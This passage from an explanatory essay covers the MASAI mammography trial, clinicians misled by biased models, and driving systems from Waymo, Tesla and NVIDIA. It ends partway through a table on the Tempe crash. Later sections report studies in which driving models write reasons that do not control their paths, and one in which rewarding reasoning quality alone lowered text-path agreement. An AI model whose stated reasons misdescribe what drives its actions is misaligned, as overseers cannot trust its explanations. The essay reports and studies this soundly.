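European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because two find slightly more cancers than one. But many countries are short of breast radiologists. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether an opaque network could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without the network.

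*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues on the first 80,033 women, describes the procedure. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which its makers had calibrated so that roughly a tenth of examinations would get each score. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without the software. The same 16 radiologists worked on both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

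The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or higher, they could also display marks on suspicious spots after reading the images without the marks. They alone decided whether to recall a woman for further tests, although they had instructions to recall the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

Among the first women in the trial, nearly all the cancers that screening found had high scores:

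| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found at screening | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | one | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | one | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The radiologists made 46,345 readings in the group with the network, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. Lång and colleagues estimate that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work at 50 examinations an hour.

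These counts can't show that it was safe to have only one reader for low scores, because a radiologist who expects to find nothing may overlook a cancer. Doctors would later diagnose many such cancers as interval cancers, which are cancers found between a normal screening result and the next screening. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers.

### Why 12% fewer is not proof of a reduction

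Women screened with the network had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 for women screened without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers of cases as 82 and 93 and reports 12% fewer interval cancers. That is correct for the women in the trial, but chance could easily have produced the difference. If the network had no effect, about 41% of trials like this one would still show a gap at least as large in either direction.

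The researchers designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning that the new procedure is at most slightly worse than the old one. They decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, given how much reading the network would save. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true ratios that fit the data) from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the network passed. It would have to be below 1 to establish superiority, but the data fit anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase.

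Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was "not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*), meaning that it was too small to do so. By a rough calculation, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

The evidence is stronger for sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught. It was 80.5% with the network and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were given the all-clear, was 98.5% in both groups, so the radiologists found more cancers without raising more false alarms.

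It is less clear how much the women gained from this. The percentages correspond to about 338 cancers found by screening with the network and 262 without it, a difference of 76. Yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, and even at the favourable end of the confidence interval there would have been only about 33 fewer. So most of the additional cancers would probably not have been discovered before the next screening. Finding them early may have allowed milder treatment, but some might never have harmed the women. Lång and colleagues raise this concern about in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Among the first 80,000 women, screening found 60 of these with the network and 38 without it.

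In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) points out that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening. The trial supports using AI to save radiologists' time, but the effect on survival is still unknown.

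### Other trials with patients

Two other prospective studies found that AI maintained or improved cancer detection in mammograms. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. The review combines these results with MASAI's but advises against using the combined figure, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

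Opaque networks have also helped in colonoscopy, where they mark possible growths on live video. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they didn't. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Neither trial measured how many patients later developed cancer.

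Doctors may also come to depend on such software. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced the software. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. This comparison was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain the drop.

Access to an accurate model does not always help doctors. In a trial with 50 physicians working through written cases, those with access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored a median of 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that doctors benefit more when they can check the output easily, though no trial has tested this directly. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in a mammogram, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making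 one.

None of these trials compared an opaque model with a readable one. MASAI shows that an opaque network can do most of a second radiologist's work in screening, but a readable model such as AsymMirai might have done so too.

### The model that took old age for pneumonia

Even a model that helps on average will sometimes be wrong, and explanations are supposed to help doctors notice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged each patient's likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

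They assessed two patients without a model and six with one. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps over the X-rays. For three of the six patients, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, the kind of shortcut that audits have found in real models.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes one of the resulting heatmaps. The heatmap highlights bones, whose low density is a sign of old age, instead of the lungs, where pneumonia would be. The researchers had expected participants to notice this and ignore the model.

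Without a model, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with each type of model:

| Model | Answer only | Answer and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| sound | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps made up for about 2 of the 11.3 points that participants lost with the biased models. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the effect could be due to chance. Heatmaps might undo more than half of the loss, but the study provides no good evidence that they undo any of it. With the unbiased model, participants who saw heatmaps gained 1.5 points more than those who didn't, which is weak evidence for a benefit.

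According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, the biased models mainly reduced specificity, meaning that participants diagnosed diseases the patients didn't have. The outlet also cautions that participants answered a web survey instead of treating patients, and that other clinicians might understand the heatmaps better. A pneumonia model that responds to the collarbones might well seem stranger to a radiologist than to a hospital physician. But the researchers had made the errors easy to spot, and heatmaps can be much harder to interpret in practice.

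In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether hiding a model's wrong predictions is safer than showing them, with 259 clinicians and similar patients. The clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the model's wrong predictions. When the software replaced those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you", the clinicians regained only part of the lost accuracy.

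Clinicians who saw the message also made different mistakes, more often failing to treat a disease that the patient had. They had confirmed beforehand that the message did not indicate whether the disease was present, but perhaps they still took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The test also favoured the method, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and could hide every wrong prediction, whereas hospital software would have to estimate which predictions were wrong.

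### Heatmaps in the hands of specialists

Studies with specialists are mostly small, and they often show each reader the same image first without help and then with it, instead of randomly assigning readers to groups. The studies find fairly consistently that heatmaps add little to the model's answer.

In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022), Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues asked four radiologists to classify 200 suspicious breast lesions as benign or malignant. The radiologists classified 75.0% of the lesions correctly on their own and 75.3% with a heatmap. When they could also see the network's classification and its certainty, their accuracy rose to 77.8%. Of the changes they made to a diagnosis because of the heatmap alone, 55% were wrong.

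The radiologists found the heatmaps unintuitive at first, because the network mainly responded to the edges of lesions while they looked for features such as asymmetry. Three of the four still considered the heatmaps useful for checking the network's quality. All four said that an answer with 70 to 80% certainty and a plausible heatmap could change their mind, so such a heatmap can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

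*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's answer, and 88.5% with both the answer and a saliency map. The improvement from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

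Explanations may help less specialised doctors more. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study of 223 physicians that used X-rays with and without marks explaining the AI's advice. The marks made internal medicine and emergency physicians more accurate but did not significantly help radiologists. The study's title refers to correct advice, so we can't tell from this result whether the marks would help anyone reject a wrong answer.

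In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared explanations of a single answer with explanations of how a model works in general. According to Healthcare in Europe, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant. Prinster and colleagues found that the type of explanation affected the physicians' accuracy and trust, even when the physicians weren't aware of it. Asking doctors which explanation helps them is therefore not a reliable way to choose one.

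### Trust is a poor substitute for accuracy

Many studies measure whether explanations make doctors trust a model, which is easier than measuring whether doctors catch its errors. Rosenbacke and colleagues found ten such studies, all with at least a moderate risk of bias. In five, explanations increased trust, and in three they had no significant effect. In the other two, they could raise or lower trust, depending on the explanation. In one of those two, 41 practitioners judged chemotherapy prescriptions. Explanations made them more willing to accept recommendations but no better at recognising wrong ones.

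Trust may also depend on whether the explanation matches what the doctor already thinks. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, showed Grad-CAM heatmaps to 12 British radiographers trained in interpreting X-rays. The radiographers' trust was higher when the heatmap highlighted places where they had already seen a problem, and they very rarely said the feedback would change their mind. A heatmap used in this way can't correct a doctor who has overlooked a problem, because it would have to highlight a place where the doctor saw nothing.

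Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnoses. The physicians preferred a box around the suspicious region combined with a written report. But half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across all the types of explanation tested.

Wrong suggestions can strongly influence even experts. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard risk categories with suggestions that the researchers had made up and presented as coming from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The effect may be smaller in practice, because 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, far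 more than with software in clinical use.

Software can also mislead doctors when it marks nothing. In a study with ten British screening readers, median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Training may not prevent such errors. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect.

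The radiologists in MASAI faced the same temptation whenever they read an examination with a low score. If they overlooked cancers for this reason, any diagnosed before the next screening are included in the 82 interval cancers. The trial measured the combined effect of the network's errors and the radiologists' reactions to them, which a test of the network alone could not do.

### From the average to the single patient

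Screening found cancer in about one in 14 women with a score of 10, and in more than one in four of the riskiest 1%. These frequencies are a good reason for a second reading, and a doctor can tell a woman what they are. But nobody can tell her why the network gave her a 10, or whether she is more like the one woman with cancer or the 13 without. A trial can justify using an opaque model by showing that patients do as well or better on average, but it doesn't explain the result for any one patient.

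That justification covers only what the researchers tested. MASAI used version 1.7.0 of the program Transpara, one make of mammography machine and one group of mostly experienced Swedish radiologists, over a single round of screening. A network can make many more errors on a different machine. The retinal system from DeepMind and Moorfields, for example, made far more wrong referrals with a new scanner until its developers retrained part of it. The MASAI researchers also did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so they can't check whether the network worked equally well for all racial and ethnic groups.

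The result doesn't cover screening without a radiologist either. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Gommers stresses that at least one radiologist still has to read every mammogram.

Software updates are a particular problem because trials are slow. The first women joined MASAI in April 2021, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026. A new version of an opaque network may have different parameters throughout, and nobody can tell from them whether it will make new mistakes. Developers of a readable model would also have to test an update, but they could see which rules or concepts had changed.

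Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions of the AI system on them. Researchers would then learn within days how a new version scores women whose later diagnoses are known, including those with interval cancers, but not how radiologists respond to the new scores and marks.

Hospitals would therefore also have to monitor results after they introduce a model, as Lång and colleagues recommend. Individual doctors are unlikely to notice a poor model, because they see its answers one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company that made it had evaluated it. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alarms were false.

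## Driving experiments: modules, single networks and written reasons

A radiologist can overrule a network before anyone treats the patient, but a driverless car has to act on its model's output within a fraction of a second. Engineers can therefore study the car's decisions only in tests beforehand or in recordings afterwards. What they find depends largely on how the developers divided the driving task.

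### One pedestrian, four modules

Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres a second (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead. The pedestrian is 2 metres to the right of the car's path and walks towards it at 1.5 metres a second. If the car doesn't brake, it covers the 20 metres in 2 seconds, by which time the pedestrian is a metre inside its path. Firm braking stops the car within 10 metres, so the car has to start braking within one second.

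A modular system divides the task among separate programs, which pass on their results in a format that people have chosen:

| Module | Task | Output in this scene |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | find objects in the latest sensor data | pedestrian, 20 m ahead, 2 m to the right |
| Tracking | link detections over time | same pedestrian, moving left at 1.5 m/s |
| Prediction | estimate where each object will go | in the car's way in 1.3 seconds |
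| Planning | choose a path and a speed | stay in lane, brake firmly |

If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, engineers can check the modules' recorded outputs in order. If the pedestrian is missing from the list of objects, that points to a fault in detection. If the list gives a moving pedestrian a speed of zero, that points to tracking. Engineers can also test the planner on its own by adding an invented pedestrian to the list. The list is a structured intermediate representation, like the tissue map in the retinal system from DeepMind and Moorfields, but having it doesn't make the modules readable. The detector is usually a large network, so engineers can see that it missed the pedestrian but can't tell why.

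This list is all the information the planner receives about the scene. In the first camera frame, perhaps only a shoulder and a shoe are visible, and the detector gives "pedestrian" a probability of 40%. If the system passes on only objects above 50%, the planner gets the same input as on an empty road. At ten frames a second, three such frames use up almost a third of the time left to start braking.

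The list also omits anything its designers didn't think of, such as a second pair of feet under the van, a ball rolling into the road or the pedestrian's eyes on a phone. Engineers can add entries, but they will always miss some. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, says that nobody can "enumerate a set of variables that are sufficient to be a good driver".

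An end-to-end driving model doesn't need such a list. One network turns the sensor data into a path, and training adjusts all its layers together. The network can slow the car in response to the feet under the van before a detector would have reported a person. But if the car fails to brake, the recording contains only the sensor data, the path and very many unnamed values in between. Developers can train an extra output that marks pedestrians, but the path may not depend on it. Engineers can still test the network from outside, as auditors do with X-ray models. For example, they can erase the pedestrian from the recording and check whether the path changes.

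### The grass verge and the bridge

Dean Pomerleau built an early network of this kind at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. It turned a camera image of about a thousand pixels into a steering direction, and it learned from a few minutes of Pomerleau's driving. On one test drive the vehicle swerved as it approached a bridge, and he had to grab the wheel. After testing the network on many images, he found that it had been steering by the grass beside the road, and the bridge had no grass.

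The network used the grass as a shortcut, just as the pneumonia model used the metal token in the corner. It had only a few thousand weights, so even a small model can contain a hidden shortcut.

In 2016 NVIDIA, a chip maker, repeated the experiment with a convolutional network of about 250,000 parameters, trained on about 72 hours of recorded driving. On a typical drive, the network steered without help about 98% of the time. It controlled only the steering, so it could not brake for a pedestrian.

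### Waymo's mixed design

Waymo's current system combines a network trained as a whole with readable intermediate outputs. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a Waymo post from December 2025, describes three main parts. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and reacts quickly. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, handles rare situations that need general knowledge, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically free. A "world decoder" uses the results of both to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car.

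The parts exchange embeddings, which are lists of learned features without names. Training adjusts all three parts to reduce the error in the final output, so the encoder learns to include whatever helps the decoder. The system also outputs objects, their properties and a map of the road in a form that people and ordinary software can read. Waymo uses these outputs to check the car's behaviour, run simulations and grade the driving. The cars run smaller models, which have the same structure as the larger ones Waymo trains first and learn to imitate them.

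In the pedestrian scene, the encoder would output a box labelled "pedestrian" and an embedding, which might include the angle of the person's head or body. Understanding AI suspects that Waymo uses a technique from one of Waymo's research papers. The system still divides the scene into objects, but training determines what it records about each one. This would avoid much of the information loss from a fixed list.

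The readable outputs make some faults easy to find. If engineers know which objects are in a scene, they can check whether the encoder reported them all. But if the box around a pedestrian is correct and the car still doesn't brake, the cause lies somewhere in the embeddings or the decoder, where nobody can read it. A correct box shows that the system detected the pedestrian, but not that the path depended on the detection. The bird classifiers that kept hidden numbers next to their visible concept scores had the same problem.

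### Checking the plan without the reason

Waymo's August 2026 post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes a separate layer in the car that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that would break a limit or risk a collision. According to the post, Waymo has this layer because pure end-to-end networks are at risk of "black box failures".

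For the pedestrian, the check could be simple arithmetic. If the network proposes to continue at 10 metres a second, the car and the pedestrian will be in the same place after 2 seconds, so the layer rejects the path. The check can prevent a crash without anyone understanding why the network proposed that path.

But the arithmetic needs the pedestrian's position and speed. If these come from the same encoder that supplies the planner, a pedestrian the encoder misses will be missing from both the plan and the check. The layer seems to rely at least partly on the network it checks, although Waymo calls it independent. The December post lists signals for validating paths among the world decoder's outputs and gives validation as one use of the readable objects. Waymo also describes the layer as AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning (training by reward), so parts of the check may be opaque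 too. Neither post gives figures for how often the layer blocks a path or how many dangerous paths it lets through.

Some decisions break no rule that such a layer could apply. Before the pedestrian appears, passing the van at 10 metres a second is legal, and no known object is on a collision course. A careful driver who noticed feet under the van would slow down anyway, but the layer can accept a path whether or not the car slows down.

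It also accepts a good path chosen for a bad reason. Suppose the car brakes because the van's hazard lights are flashing, which in the training data often happened when people were getting out. The path is right this time, but you can't tell from it that the car might fail to brake next to a van without flashing lights. Pomerleau's network would have passed such a check on every road with a grass verge. A layer with the position of the railing could have blocked the swerve at the bridge, but until then nobody would have found out that the network was relying on the grass.

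### The argument for fewer parts

Tesla and the British company Wayve have moved further away from modules. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, says the modular approach was "so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI. But he also says that "codifying human values was really difficult", and Tesla replaced its old code with an end-to-end design. He may mean cases like the parked van, where someone writing rules for a planner has to decide how much to slow down for a person who may not be there, and how long the drivers behind can reasonably wait. A network can learn a compromise from millions of examples of human driving, although no one can then look up what that compromise is.

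Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, says the older approach would "break down the autonomy problem into a bunch of different components" and mostly engineer them by hand. Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities. Both companies also point to the history of AI, in which simple designs with more data and computing power have often beaten elaborate ones. This happened on image and speech benchmarks when learned features replaced hand-made ones.

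Waymo accepts much of this argument. In its August post, it dismisses the many small modules of early systems as "modular spaghetti" and recommends fewer, larger models. But Dolgov calls a single network "wildly inadequate" for safe, large-scale driving without a human, because such networks are slow, imprecise about distances and hard to validate. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company tried pure end-to-end systems and found they didn't meet its safety standard. Waymo has not published that comparison, and Axios points out that the industry standards Waymo wants would favour its own head start.

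The designs may also be more alike than the companies' statements suggest. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, not how many parts it has, so Waymo's system is end-to-end too. Wayve's diagrams include a "safety expert sub-system", which may resemble Waymo's encoder, according to Understanding AI. All these networks are opaque, and the companies mainly disagree about how many readable outputs and outside checks to add to them.

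### Alpamayo's written reasons

NVIDIA has tried another way of making an end-to-end model readable, by having it write a reason before it outputs a path. Its paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text and movements. The model receives video from several cameras and the car's recent motion, but no lidar or radar data. It first writes a short text called a Chain of Causation, for example that the car should stop to yield to a pedestrian. A second, smaller network then produces the car's path for roughly the next six seconds as 64 points, one for every tenth of a second. It calculates an acceleration and a curvature for each step, so that a real car can follow the path.

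The smaller network receives both the text and the internal values that the larger network calculated from the images and the car's motion. The text can therefore influence the path, but information about the pedestrian can also reach the path without passing through the text.

On the computer NVIDIA tested, the whole calculation took 99 milliseconds, and writing a text of 40 word pieces took 70 of them. In the pedestrian scene, the car travels 70 centimetres in that time.

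Earlier collections of driving explanations were often vague ("be cautious") or cited causes that hadn't yet happened at the time of the decision. NVIDIA designed its training text to avoid both faults. Each example could name at most one decision about speed and one about direction, from a fixed list that includes yielding, changing lanes and "nudging" sideways around an obstacle. For sudden events, the software picked a moment about half a second before the driver reacted. Annotators listed possible causes using only the two seconds of video before that moment, then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and wrote a sentence connecting the causes to the driver's action. People wrote or verified only about a tenth of the examples, and language models such as GPT-5 produced the rest in a similar way.

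The annotators' written reasons are guesses, because nobody asked the drivers. If a driver in the training data slowed down after noticing feet under a van, but the annotator noticed only that the road narrowed there, the example would pair a good path with the wrong reason. A model trained on such examples could learn to slow down because of the feet while giving the narrowing road as its reason.

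### How much the reasons helped

NVIDIA compared versions of a small model with 500 million parameters, each trained to output different things. It measured accuracy by having the model propose six paths and taking the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six:

| Output of the model | Error, ordinary scenes | Error, difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| path only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
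| short manoeuvre labels and path | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Chain of Causation and path | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

In difficult scenes, the written reasons reduced the error by about 12%, but roughly half of that improvement came from labels such as "gentle decelerate" that name a manoeuvre without giving a reason.

NVIDIA also had the models drive through 75 difficult scenes in a simulator. The model with written reasons left the road in 11% of them (plus or minus 2 points), compared with 17% (plus or minus 3) for the model without. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scene and well within the margin of error. When NVIDIA counted only leaving the road and encounters that were the car's fault, the average distance between incidents was practically the same for both models. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), an overview of the Alpamayo models, gives a 35%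 reduction in close encounters, but in the first version of the paper, leaving the road fell by 35% and close encounters by 25%.

NVIDIA then trained the model further with rewards. When it rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, as graded by another model, the grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But the text matched the path in only 53% of cases, down from 62%, and the path became slightly less accurate. When NVIDIA also rewarded agreement between text and path, they matched in 85% of cases and the path became more accurate than before.

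### Driving without text or images

NVIDIA advertises that the written reasons make decisions "inspectable and auditable". That is true only if the reasons are connected to the path. Driving is unusually well suited to testing this, because researchers can change the text and measure in metres how far the path moves.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several models on about 50,000 real driving scenes and withheld different information from each. They tested the models on 2,800 scenes and scored three seconds of driving out of 100. A model that used images, the car's recent motion and route, and written reasoning scored 92.4 in simulation. The score was 92.6 without the reasoning, and 92.5 without the reasoning and the images. Only removing the motion and route information made a large difference, lowering the score to 79.2.

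The blind model's success reflects the test as much as the models. Most cars continue roughly as before over three seconds, so a model can do well by extending the recent motion. A blind car would hit the pedestrian behind the van, but such scenes were evidently rare in the test. The blind model collided in 2.45% of scenes and the model with images and reasoning in 2.15%, a difference of about eight scenes.

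Song and colleagues also changed the inputs of trained models. They mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but didn't change the images. In every case they inspected, the text still gave correct reasons for the original direction, while the path went the other way. In another test, they replaced the decision in the text with an incompatible one from a different scene, and the driving score stayed at 92.2. The score may not reflect small changes in the path, though. The models were also fairly small and trained by the researchers themselves, so neither result shows what a model like Alpamayo does.

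### Editing the reasons

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four published models, including two versions of Alpamayo. They let each model write its reason, edited the text, and had the model calculate the path again from the same images. Any change in wording might move the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

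The table gives the average shift over the whole path for the three models they tested on NVIDIA's driving data. The last column shows how often the unedited path ended on the side, left or right, that the model's own text had named:

| Model | Decision changed | Text deleted | Cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
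| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

For AutoVLA, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Replacing the reason with a row of dots also changed the path more than changing the decision did. In the fourth model, ORION, changing the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

The meaning of the text does affect the path Alpamayo-1.5 plans. Changing the decision in the text moved the end of the path by an average of 2.1 metres, about the width of a car, and two other ways of altering the decision had nearly as much effect. The older Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly to only one of the three kinds of edit. According to Manalu and colleagues, the newer version differs only in having had reward training after learning from examples. This training may have strengthened the link between text and path, but it may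 not be the only cause, because NVIDIA also lists a newer base model for Alpamayo-1.5. Even in Alpamayo-1.5, the largest effect of an edited text was a fifth of the effect of losing the cameras. Deleting the text changed the path no more than rewording it, so the model can apparently plan much the same path without a written reason.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result for the same model. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with texts that called for incompatible manoeuvres, its path didn't change at all. But they tested only one scene, while Manalu and colleagues used 349 recorded driving events, so the larger study is better evidence.

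The main part of Chembu and colleagues' work tests whether models can tell which objects affect the car. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb doesn't affect it yet but soon could, whereas a car parked well out of the way probably never will. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% of 7,285 such questions correctly, less than the 45.8% expected from guessing, although answers in the wrong format counted as errors. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model from the family Alpamayo is built on, got 70.6%. Across 13 models, the quality of the answers was almost unrelated to the accuracy of the paths (a correlation of −0.1). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5, so this is only weak evidence that the two are independent.

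### Agreement is not control

The last column of the table seems to contradict the others. AutoVLA's path nearly always ended on the side its text had named, but changing the text had little effect on the path. Both can be true if the text and the path have a common cause, such as the driving instruction AutoVLA also receives. An instruction to turn left could produce a text about turning left and, separately, a path to the left.

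Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that text and path must agree if the text controls the path, but can also agree when it doesn't. To demonstrate control, someone has to change the text, for example from "keep lane" to "turn right", and get a right turn. The match between text and path that NVIDIA rewarded in training is therefore useful but doesn't prove that the reasons are faithful.

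Alpamayo's near-chance result in the last column may be partly an artefact of the measurement. Manalu and colleagues compared the stated direction with the side where the path ended. Many of Alpamayo's texts describe a nudge around an obstacle, which NVIDIA defines as a temporary shift. A car that moves left around a van and then returns to the middle of its lane may end up slightly to the right of where it started. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart in a similar test on other data, so its texts probably referred to real turns more often than Alpamayo's did.

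Manalu and colleagues also erased objects that the models' reasons had mentioned. Both Alpamayo versions and AutoVLA then stopped mentioning the missing object, so their texts depend on the images. But the new path did not always match the new text. In one of Alpamayo-1.5's failures, the text changed while the path stayed nearly the same.

Foutter and colleagues instead inserted dangers into 66 recorded scenes, including fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists. Gemini drew the dangers and also judged the responses. Alpamayo-1.5's text was appropriate in 16.9% of the scenes and its path in 15.4%, but both were appropriate in only 4.6%. In one scene, the model wrote that the car should yield to a cyclist, but planned a path that steered to the side without slowing down. None of the models had trained on artificial images, so these rates are probably lower than they would be on a real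 road.

### What it would take to make the text count

Foutter and colleagues then trained a driving model with an extra reward for consistency. A second network checked each step from the scene to the text to the path. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, every step was consistent in 61.4%, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The average error of the path rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Gemini graded this test too, and the checking network had learned from Gemini's judgements, so the grading may favour the new model. On the inserted dangers, Foutter and colleagues report 1.6 times Alpamayo's rate of matching responses, but that is five scenes against three.

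*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) proposes training on examples from a planner that follows written rules. The accompanying text lists the rules and safety checks that determined the planner's path, so nobody has to guess at a human driver's reasons. But a network trained on these examples could still learn to produce the path directly from the images and learn to write the text separately, so it would need the same editing tests.

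It isn't obvious that the path should always follow the text. If someone replaces "stop for the pedestrian" with "the road is clear", the safest response is to brake anyway, yet an editing test would count braking as a sign of a weak link between reason and action. Developers could guarantee the link by giving the path network only the text. The car would then depend on a few dozen words, which leave out even more of the scene than a modular system's list of objects.

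The text may also come from a different model than the one in the car. NVIDIA now describes the Alpamayo models as teachers that run in data centres and that developers can use to train smaller models for cars. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that a faster model may keep the improvement in driving but lose the connection between reasons and actions. Tests on the large model can't rule this out, so developers would have to repeat them on the smaller one in the car.

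## Crash investigations and road records

After a road crash, investigators have to work with whatever the car recorded. Two of the best-documented crashes, in Tempe in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, involved modular systems with readable parts. Investigators could explain a great deal from the records, but the readable parts did not prevent either crash.

### 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had built from a Volvo killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. It is generally considered the first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates accidents and recommends changes, used Uber's data to reconstruct what the software had calculated. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and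 driving at 71 km/h. The software tracked her until the end, but it changed her label again and again:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object in turn | along the next lane and stationary in turn |
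| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
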